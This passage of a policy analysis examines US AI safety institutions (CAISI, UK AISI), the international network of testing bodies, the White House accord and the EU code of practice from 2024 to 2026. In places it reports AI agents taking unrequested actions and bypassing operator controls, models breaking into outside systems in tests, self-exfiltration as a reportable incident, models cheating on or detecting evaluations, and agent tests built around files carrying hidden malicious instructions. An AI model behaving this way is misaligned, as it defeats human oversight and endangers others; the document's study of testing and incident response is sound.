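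Another task was to prepare for failures of AI systems. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's call for the government to build AI into its existing incident response procedures, so that a failure does little harm to critical services. NIST held a workshop on this in May 2026. In October, CAISI and two national security agencies released ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices cover AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that take actions nobody asked for and bypass their operators' controls. They advise developers to watch for such behaviour, shut it down, confirm that it is contained before the agents resume work, and notify the government.

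Vance had not discussed harm of this kind in Paris. The guidance suggests that the administration will work on loss of control once there are real incidents to respond to, even though it avoids the language of AI safety.

The plan also led NIST to drop "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations that had advised the institute. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the renamed consortium has six task groups, including one on risks and impacts and one on chemical and biological security.

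### Money, staff and directors

CAISI is small for its task. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, UK AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, puts it at about $15 million for the year because it includes half of a two-year government loan. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Both accounts imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

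This shortage predates the renaming, as Congress had given the old institute only up to $10 million for 2024. A bill in the House of Representatives would raise the centre's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law, making the centre harder for a president to abolish. Separate draft legislation would authorise $100 million, but Transformer thought it had little chance in the current Congress.

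The centre has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. But the centre has kept some respected specialists, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI and was the centre's head of AI safety in July.

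In the autumn of 2026, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others expect the arrangement to bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but foreign governments have particular reason to worry about interference, because an American test result is of little use to them if they suspect that political staff have edited it.

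### More testing, less publication

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Microsoft wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it had also reached an agreement with the British institute.

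Outsiders learn little from this work. The Commerce Department took details of the new agreements off its website in May without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. The incident practices still came out in October, and at least one assessment appeared after June, so the Associated Press's claim that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too strong.

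NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint British and American tests of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes gave the model a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes published the assessment on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for letting anyone download it.

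The test shows that American and British officials can still do useful joint work quickly. It is weaker evidence of cooperation with governments whose rules Washington dislikes, because UK AISI has no regulatory powers and the model was Chinese. The other assessments on NIST's website under the CAISI name also deal with Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Z.ai. In 2024 the two institutes published joint tests of two American models, Claude and o1. An ally that wants to know how dangerous the leading American models are must now rely on its own testers, the companies or the British.

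The institute's domestic work therefore stayed mostly the same when it was renamed in June 2025, but its international work changed in substance on the day of the announcement. A year later, separate decisions reduced how much it published.

CAISI's tests also seem to have had little influence on the government's biggest decisions about frontier models. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI appears to have tested the Anthropic system days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its technical capabilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle for influence among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders.

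An executive order of 2 June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14. PPC Land points out that the order rests on the same idea as the safety review that Trump had abolished 17 months earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). So by mid-2026 the administration wanted to see powerful models early, and it disagreed with the old approach mainly about how much foreign governments and the public should share in the results.

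### Britain drops the same word

Britain had renamed its institute four months before the United States did. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

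The timing suggests American influence. Vance had spoken in Paris three days earlier, and Prime Minister Keir Starmer was due to visit Trump in Washington that month, hoping to avoid tariffs. The remark about freedom of speech also responded to a complaint American officials were making about European rules, and an institute that mainly tested models for dangerous capabilities had no obvious need to mention free speech.

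Domestic reasons could explain the rest. The Labour government wanted AI to produce economic growth, and "security" fit that aim more easily than "safety". The institute had concentrated on severe risks from the start, so the new description was closer to what its staff already did. The institute also did not narrow its work to suit Washington. In March 2025 UK AISI set out its approach to technical solutions for both misuse and loss of control, and Lutnick's mandate for CAISI did not include loss of control.

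No public evidence shows that Washington asked for the change. Most likely, British ministers chose the new emphasis for their own reasons, and American politics affected the timing and some of the wording. If they hoped for goodwill on trade, they got little at first. A week later, on 21 February, Trump issued a memorandum that threatened action over British taxes and platform rules.

Dropping "safety" from the US institute's name may mean little by itself, since UK AISI also dropped the word but kept its budget and its influence in government. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. Funding and political backing explain that difference better than either institute's name.

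### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn of 2026 the administration turned to the companies themselves. On 29 September, after several of them had disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

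- internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary, though its text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding. The accord is broader than Lutnick's "demonstrable risks" because it includes alignment, which concerns whether a model does what its developers intend. But the four layers don't include a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to define that level for themselves.

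The Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing has if the companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. The draft bill that would authorise $100 million for the centre offers one possible answer, as it would also have the centre license and oversee the private auditors. Without an arrangement like this, the companies can limit an auditor's access or stop using one whose findings they dislike.

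On the day of the accord, Trump signed the order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents. The new term can refer to any AI, because the order did not introduce a separate category of more powerful systems. Five days later, on 4 October, he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that choosing security officials showed a push to treat model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy.

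The Force must report to Trump within 120 days, by about February 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes Clayton: "the risk of not being first is high". His remit includes risks to infrastructure, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. Such a duty would also matter to other governments, because Washington cannot reliably warn them about incidents that companies are free to withhold from it.

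## The international network of AI safety institutes

CAISI works with most of its foreign counterparts through a group that testing bodies from ten governments founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network). Its members include several governments that face US tariffs, as well as the European Union, whose digital rules the US wants changed. If US policy had disrupted technical cooperation among allies, some of the damage should have shown up in the Network.

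### San Francisco, November 2024

The Network grew out of a statement of intent leaders issued at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Italy and Germany had signed the statement and were possible members, but Kenya took the last place, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) by the Washington think tank CSIS. The other nine members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

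The US Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. The US institute became the Network's first chair. TIME reported that Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said it was not smart to advance AI as quickly as possible without thinking about the consequences.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) sets out four priorities: research on risks, common practices for testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and help for countries with less expertise. The founders "plan to" pursue these priorities, and the statement qualifies all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". No member has to test a model or show another member its results.

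Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. They announced the money for research on AI-generated fakes, such as fraudulent impersonations and sexual images of children, but some of it had a wider purpose. A fund backed by AI developers and philanthropies promised $1 million for safeguards against risks to security and public safety. The US foreign aid agency, USAID, promised the largest share, $3.8 million, for safe and responsible AI in the countries it worked with, including research on fakes. Some of that money may never have arrived, because the Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, but the total includes only one year.

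The members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These qualities are largely uncontroversial, and they don't establish how much risk is acceptable.

### How a joint test works

The members' most useful contribution to the San Francisco meeting was a small experiment. American, British and Singaporean testers had each run the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta lets anyone download, to see whether they got the same results.

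The testers picked three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether a model will invent an answer. MMMLU tests a model in fourteen languages. The testers knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but used them because they wanted to learn about testing rather than evaluate Llama.

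The three teams met weekly in October and November 2024. Each recorded its choices, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers, how long an answer could be and how to word the instructions. They also used two software platforms, Inspect and Moonshot. Then they compared scores on the two benchmarks that all three had run.

| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after correction | SQuAD2.0 |
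|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | no change | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | no change | 82.7% |

All three teams had given the model eight worked examples of maths problems and asked it to reason step by step, so a gap of 6.5 points on GSM8K was suspicious. They exchanged their code and the model's answers, read the answers together, and found that the gap came from limits on answer length and from how the software picked out the final number from the model's text. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 percent. A team working alone could easily have published the lower score without suspecting an error.

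The gap on SQuAD2.0 was harder to resolve because nobody had made a mistake. The Americans had spent more time improving their instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, while the British and Singaporeans had given it basic instructions. The American score was over nine points higher than the British one. Because the scores measured the model's performance with different amounts of help, the institutes discussed reporting a range of results instead of a single number.

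### Two larger exercises and a smaller American role

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris during the February 2025 summit. In one part, members translated about 700 questions into nine languages, producing over 6,000 new prompts, and used them to test two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. An AI model graded the answers and native speakers checked the grades. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. In some languages, including Malay and Mandarin, the models gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions.

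Members published a third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others, a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. Others were harmless requests that an agent could handle dangerously, such as posting a set of messages when one of them contained a password.

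The larger of the two agents passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23 percent. These results were much worse than those of the earlier conversation tests, although the models and tasks were different. They also make the agents look somewhat more dangerous than they were, because an agent could fail a harmless task by not completing it. The testers could not leave the grading to AI models, which disagreed with human graders in roughly a quarter of cases and were usually more lenient.

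In a separate part of the July exercise, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office measured agents' hacking skills with two sets of tasks. The agents had run into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. A low score may therefore come from a broken test rather than a harmless model, and a government deciding whether a model is safe to release would need to know which.

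The US institute helped lead the first exercise, but the American role in this work shrank quickly. In February 2025, the Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* credited the United States with "input and analysis" on the cybersecurity tests. By July the United States was missing from the list of nine participants, which included every other member. Japan's AI Safety Institute wrote that ten countries had taken part in the joint testing, but it may have counted all the Network's members.

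The reorganisation explains the absence better than a lack of interest does. The Commerce Department had renamed the institute six weeks before the results came out, and the institute had few staff. American officials may have cared little about how a model behaves in Farsi or Telugu, but they had reason to be interested in cyberattacks, which were among the national security risks Lutnick had just told CAISI to concentrate on. Trade is a poor explanation because the Americans had already stepped back by February 2025, two months before Trump announced his reciprocal tariffs.

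The United States continued to attend the Network's meetings. When the directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources listed every member except Kenya as present. *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the British and American name changes had led to speculation about the Network's direction. After the meeting, a South Korean official said the members had agreed to keep working together on safety research despite their different national approaches (MLex, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*).

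### San Diego and the new name

CAISI hosted the next meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. There the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator.

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the official reasons for the new focus, which was meant to reflect the members' long-term priorities and help the science of evaluation keep up with AI. The government also argued that public trust was vital to the adoption of AI, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust a necessity. Adam Beaumont, UK AISI's interim director, said that companies were developing and deploying AI globally, so governments had to evaluate it globally too.

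None of this explains why the network dropped "safety" from its name. The founders had already made testing one of their four priorities, and trust is as good a reason for safety work as for measurement. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) noted the omission in its headline, but the British statement did not mention it.

The published reasons for the changes do not include an American request, but the circumstances point to American influence. The United States and Britain had both removed "safety" from their institutes' names earlier that year, while Singapore and Canada still had it in theirs in mid-2026. The members probably saw the new name as a small concession that would keep the United States involved, since American officials would have found it awkward to host a safety network after Lutnick's announcement. British leadership fits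 the same explanation, because it let the Americans stay in the group without having to run it. Britain also had the largest testing body.

Members also changed how they described their purpose. In 2024 they said they wanted to understand "potential global risks" and reduce harm. Since the San Diego meeting they have mostly talked about trust, adoption and better measurement.

### What the members have agreed about testing

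In February 2026 the members published eight areas of agreement and five open questions about automated evaluations (tests that a computer can grade), which UK AISI sets out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The members agree, for example, that evaluators should decide what to measure before they start, because otherwise they can run many tests and choose a flattering interpretation afterwards. They also agree that evaluators should publish enough about their methods for someone else to repeat the test, and should report how uncertain their results are so that nobody mistakes a difference of one or two points for real progress.

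One question that members and companies could not settle was whether evaluators should use a risk model, which explains how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. For example, a high score on a biology exam is worrying only if the exam tests knowledge that a would-be attacker lacks. Institutes that governments had set up to study severe risks might have been expected to start with a risk model, although many legitimate tests, such as those that help a company choose a product, don't need one.

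Another question was how much evaluators should share. Publishing more makes their work easier to check, but a detailed account of how to get dangerous information out of a model could also help an attacker. The answer matters for any agreement between governments, because they will be most reluctant to share the test results they most need from one another.

In its own announcement on 13 February, NIST credited CAISI with founding the Network, although CAISI had a different name and mandate in November 2024. NIST also said that CAISI took part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The British account of the same work contains none of these aims except, loosely, innovation. Still, the administration chose to claim credit for a project it had inherited from Biden rather than keep quiet about it.

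The members planned to meet again at the New Delhi summit that month. Their latest meeting on record was in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another large research conference. There they released their first full guide to good practice, which turns the general principles from February into instructions for outside evaluators, such as companies that test other companies' models.

Evaluators often adjust the instructions they give a model until it does as well as it can. If they then report its score on the same questions they used to make those adjustments, the score will be too high, as a student's would be after seeing the exam. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore recommends using two to five questions to get a feel for the model, 70 to 80 percent of the questions to improve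 the instructions, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final result.

The guide also addresses the problem that the American and British testers had with SQuAD2.0. It recommends always grading answers the same way, but allows evaluators to give models different instructions when measuring what they are capable of, since a prompt that suits one model may lower another's performance. It also recommends that evaluators check the models' answers for signs of cheating, such as looking up the solutions online, and report any sign that a model detected that it was being tested.

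UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that three institutes published their own answers to some of the February questions. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while holding back dangerous material, such as test questions about biological weapons. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision their results would inform. Singapore's institute explained how to test a complete product rather than the model inside it. The question of whether to use risk models remained open.

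### Strain and continuity

In July 2026 the Network had the same ten members as in November 2024. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* lists continued American membership as one of the AI policies in which the Trump administration has kept paying some attention to risk. The Network's July guide builds mainly on draft guidance from NIST and refers readers to a paper that CAISI and UK AISI wrote together. American ideas about testing therefore had a large influence on what the members agreed in 2026, even though American testers had dropped out of the joint exercises in 2025.

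The Network's published work has narrowed, however. In 2024 the founders listed shared approaches to interpreting tests as a priority, but the 2026 guide excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of whether a model makes people better at a dangerous task. The members said they started with automated tests because these are cheap and likely to be among the first that new evaluators run, and that they might cover the other kinds later. None of the published documents mentions an American objection to any topic. But the topics the members chose first are also the least likely to cause a political argument, and they have not announced a new joint test since July 2025.

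Trade disputes have had little visible effect on the Network's work. Five of the other nine members face the tariffs that USTR proposed in November 2026: the EU, France (as an EU country), Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The Network's last recorded meeting was in July, so it is too early to look for effects of those proposals. Earlier tariffs provide a better test. In July 2025, a week after Trump renewed his tariff threats against Japan and South Korea, both countries sent their institutes' directors to meet the Americans in Vancouver. The EU was facing a similar threat on 17 July, when the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) publicised the office's part in the Network's work. A year later, the members finished their guide in the same month that the United States imposed its forced-labour tariffs.

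This is some evidence that governments can keep technical work apart from trade disputes, but I would not put much weight on it, because the work requires so little of them. The joint tests relied mostly on public benchmarks and on models that anyone could download, and the published results leave out which model did worse. A government angry about tariffs gains nothing by refusing to discuss how to word a test question. Trade disputes would be more likely to damage cooperation where a government has to trust another with something valuable, such as a dangerous finding about an unreleased model. If that kind of sharing has declined, outsiders would probably not know.

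### From a shared measurement to a shared rule

Governments that share a measurement can test the same model and expect roughly the same result. To turn the measurement into a rule, they also have to agree on what result is unacceptable, what a developer must do when a model reaches it, and who checks. Two countries can calibrate their breath tests for drivers identically and still have different alcohol limits. The Network has worked on measurement but left out the interpretation of results, so it has not addressed which results are unacceptable.

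But a common limit is of little use without a common test. If the American, British and Singaporean governments had agreed in 2024 to require extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80 percent on SQuAD2.0, the Americans would have found Llama 3.1 above the limit and the other two would have found it below. Meta could have cited whichever result it preferred, and each government might have suspected the others of misapplying the rule. SQuAD2.0 tests a harmless ability, but the same thing could happen with a test of hacking or knowledge of biological weapons.

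The Network's methods could support a binding agreement even if its members never negotiate one. Diplomats who wanted to require testing before release could cite an existing method instead of inventing one. A government that doubted another's result could repeat the test. Developers might accept a rule more readily if one set of tests satisfied several governments.

The Network's methods already have a small link to regulation. A footnote in its guide cites a requirement in the EU's code of practice that signatories show their evaluations are valid and reproducible. A company could follow a method that American officials helped to write and use the results to show that it complies with European law. That would be useful to companies and awkward for CAISI, given its instructions on foreign regulation. But the footnote creates no obligation for anyone outside the code, and the United States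 has not accepted the European requirement by contributing to the guide.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that the members move closer to rules by working towards a consensus on the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. A consensus could have given governments a common basis for judging the frameworks, but the members chose automated evaluations for their first guide instead.

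The guide leaves out the tests that a frontier agreement would need most. Researchers may have to compare people who use a model with people who don't to find out whether it would help a beginner make a biological weapon. They also have to test a model working as an agent to find out whether it would break into other computers. The members intend to give particular attention to agents in their next guidance, which could be more relevant to a binding agreement than anything they have published so far.

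An agreement that included China would also need Chinese officials to accept the tests. They had no part in designing the Network's methods and might object to a standard that their main rival helped write. The members could invite them, as Britain did to the Bletchley summit, but NIST's stated aim of countering authoritarian influence makes an American invitation unlikely.

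## US pressure on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union has gone further than any other member of the Network in turning tests of frontier models into rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and its code of practice explains how to do so. In April 2025 the Trump administration asked the European Commission to change the draft code and pause the Act. The request directly targeted rules on frontier safety, not taxes or online platforms.

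### What developers must do

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models in a few broad articles, and the code supplies the detail. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the code for the European Commission, and about 1,000 companies, governments, campaigners and other interested parties could comment on the drafts. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that it does.

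*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to the most advanced models. It lists four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and the loss of human control over a model.

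Before releasing a model, a company has to identify the risks the model poses, test it, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm could be. It then compares the result with limits it has set itself, as under the Seoul commitments. These limits are usually tiers of capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model can already do, so that the company decides in advance how it would respond. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests have missed something. If the risk is too high, it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime.

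The code goes beyond the Seoul commitments mainly by having companies give their evidence to a regulator. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report justifying each model release. The report includes test results and random samples of the model's answers, so officials can check whether the company has interpreted the results fairly.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model before release. A company can skip this if the new model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, it must give outside researchers free access for further tests, including to a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than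 30 working days.

Companies also have to report serious incidents. The deadline runs from the day a company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies itself out of its developer's systems
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

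Under the code, a developer whose model broke into another company's computers during a test, as happened to several American companies in 2026, would probably have five days to tell the AI Office. But the code creates no duty to warn governments outside the EU, so it does only part of what an international warning system would have to do.

The code gives the Network a possible role. When companies list a model's risks, they must consider relevant information from the AI Office and from initiatives it has endorsed for this purpose, and the drafters gave the Network as an example. American testers could therefore influence how companies comply with European law, if the AI Office endorsed the Network and CAISI were willing to take part.

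CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models, and thought it might shape expectations in other countries. If it did, the code would be useful to anyone negotiating a binding agreement. That possibility also gives Washington a reason to care about the code beyond its effect in Europe.

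### The letter of April 2025

The US Mission to the EU sent the Commission and several European governments a letter objecting to the code. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported the letter for the news service MLex on 25 April, in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*. The Mission did not publish it, so the public knows its contents from journalists who saw it or spoke to people who had.

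The Mission called the code excessively burdensome and offered EU officials access to American technology experts, Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli report in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Bloomberg). It also complained that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act" (quoted in Haeck, 2025, *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, POLITICO). The Commission had recently begun to talk more about innovation, and the Mission used this to argue for a lighter code.

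According to Bertuzzi's *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (2025), the US asked for more flexibility, less prescriptive detail, a closer fit with the AI Act, stronger protection for trade secrets and a clearer relationship with EU copyright law. He describes the document as an official démarche, a formal diplomatic request, to pause the Act or at least fix the code. A source told Bloomberg that the US wanted the Act's implementation paused unless the EU addressed its concerns (*US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*). On either account, the US would have accepted changes to the code instead of a pause.

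None of these reports mentions a trade threat in the letter. The Europeans had good reason to think about tariffs anyway, because Trump had announced his reciprocal tariffs at the start of April and had promised in a February memorandum to respond to burdensome foreign regulation. In the week the letter became public, the Commission fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million, and a White House spokesman called the fines "economic extortion". The absence of a threat still matters, because governments often object to each other's draft rules, and the offer of experts suggests the Mission wanted to negotiate over the text as well as block it.

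Companies had raised most of the objections first. In February, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called the code "unworkable and infeasible". He said that the new administration was ready to defend American technology companies and that Meta would make sure it understood their experience in Europe. A Google executive complained that same month about the copyright rules and outside testing. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry comment on the March draft in the German parliament's lobby register, uses much the same language as the Mission, calling parts of the code overly complex, inflexible and beyond what the Act requires.

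Vance complained in Paris that dominant companies were the ones asking for safety rules. Two months later, some of the largest incumbents were fighting a set of safety rules and the administration took their side, which fits poorly with his complaint.

### From the third draft to the final code

The Americans were criticising the third draft, which the experts had published on 11 March. The Commission then missed its legal deadline of 2 May and published the final code on 10 July. Haeck describes heavy lobbying by the US government in the weeks before the deadline, while an industry group blamed the delay on long arguments about proposals outside the Act's scope. The third draft was also late, having been due in mid-February according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

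The safety commitments in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) compare with the final version as follows.

| Subject | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of safety commitments | 16 | 10 |
| Outside evaluation before release | Independent assessment of the risks, including tests, unless the model is safe enough | Independent tests, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or no qualified evaluator can be found |
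| Protection against theft | At least level 3 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, or equivalent | A goal that the company sets, which must cover skilled non-state attackers and insiders |
| Whistleblowers | Separate commitment not to retaliate | Non-retaliation is one example of a healthy risk culture |
| Serious incidents | Report to the AI Office | Report to the AI Office |

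The drafters went from 16 commitments to ten mostly by merging related ones, so the cuts were smaller than they look. For example, they moved the duty to review a safety framework into the commitment to have one.

Protection for whistleblowers became weaker, although companies must still obey EU whistleblower law. The security rule changed mainly in form. The final code defines the non-state attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. That is close to RAND's description of the attackers its third security level should stop. But the drafters also removed the commitment to reach RAND's higher levels, which matter for preventing theft by a foreign intelligence service.

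The requirement for outside evaluation is the best test of American influence because companies had attacked it so strongly. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, notes that the drafters kept it mandatory despite earlier talk of removing it. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation, had complained that the third draft would let companies avoid outside assessment by relying on their own expertise. The final code has no such exemption, but its requirement is narrower in that evaluators must test the model rather than assess its risks as a whole.

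Other parts of the code became stricter. The final version added to what companies must report, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2025). In the separate chapter on copyright, the drafters replaced promises of "best efforts" with firm commitments, as the law firm Freshfields observes, even though copyright was among the American complaints.

The drafters weakened the code more before the Mission wrote its letter than afterwards. In March the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that they had considerably diluted the safeguards since the first draft, although they had made it harder for companies to excuse themselves from outside assessment. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) criticised the draft for leaving discrimination and privacy off the list of risks that companies had to examine. Some members of the European Parliament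 also objected, worrying that the Commission might be trying to please the Trump administration, according to Fortune (2025). Lobbying by American technology companies is another explanation. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory blamed this lobbying for weakening the code.

The March changes to the code may have been a concession to the US government before it had asked for one. If so, the concession had little to do with frontier safety, since the drafters dropped mandatory checks for discrimination but kept those for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

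The American letter may have contributed to a shorter and more flexible code, but its separate effect is impossible to measure, because companies wanted the same changes and the experts had promised in March to simplify the text. Against the administration's wishes, the Commission published the code, kept outside testing and did not pause the duties on general-purpose models, which began to apply on 2 August 2025.

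### Which American companies signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the signatories, which in September 2026 included the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and Writer. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta was not on the list. Kaplan had announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing, as the Mission had, that the code went beyond the Act.

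Every leading American developer except Meta accepted the code's section on frontier risks. Google signed despite its complaints about outside testing, and xAI accepted the safety rules but not the copyright rules. In May, before the final text came out, an EU official told Euronews (2025) that the change of administration had not made American companies pull back.

The companies had reasons to sign even if they disliked the code. The AI Act binds them either way, and the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Many had also published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit, so they already did part of what the code requires. But their signatures weaken the argument that the rules are unworkable, since the companies that build most of the world's frontier models have agreed to work with them.

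The administration has since moved closer to the code. The White House accord of September 2026 has four layers of control: managers responsible for each risk, a risk officer with no duties in product development, independent testing, and oversight by a committee of the board. Signatories of the European code had already agreed to very similar controls. The accord lacks the code's reporting duties and its ban on releasing a model whose risks the developer has found unacceptable.

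Seventeen months after calling the EU's code excessively burdensome, the administration was asking American companies for many of the same things. Incidents during those months may have changed some officials' minds about the risks. Even so, the main American objection now seems to be that a foreign regulator can enforce the rules. That objection is a serious obstacle to a binding agreement with inspections or penalties.

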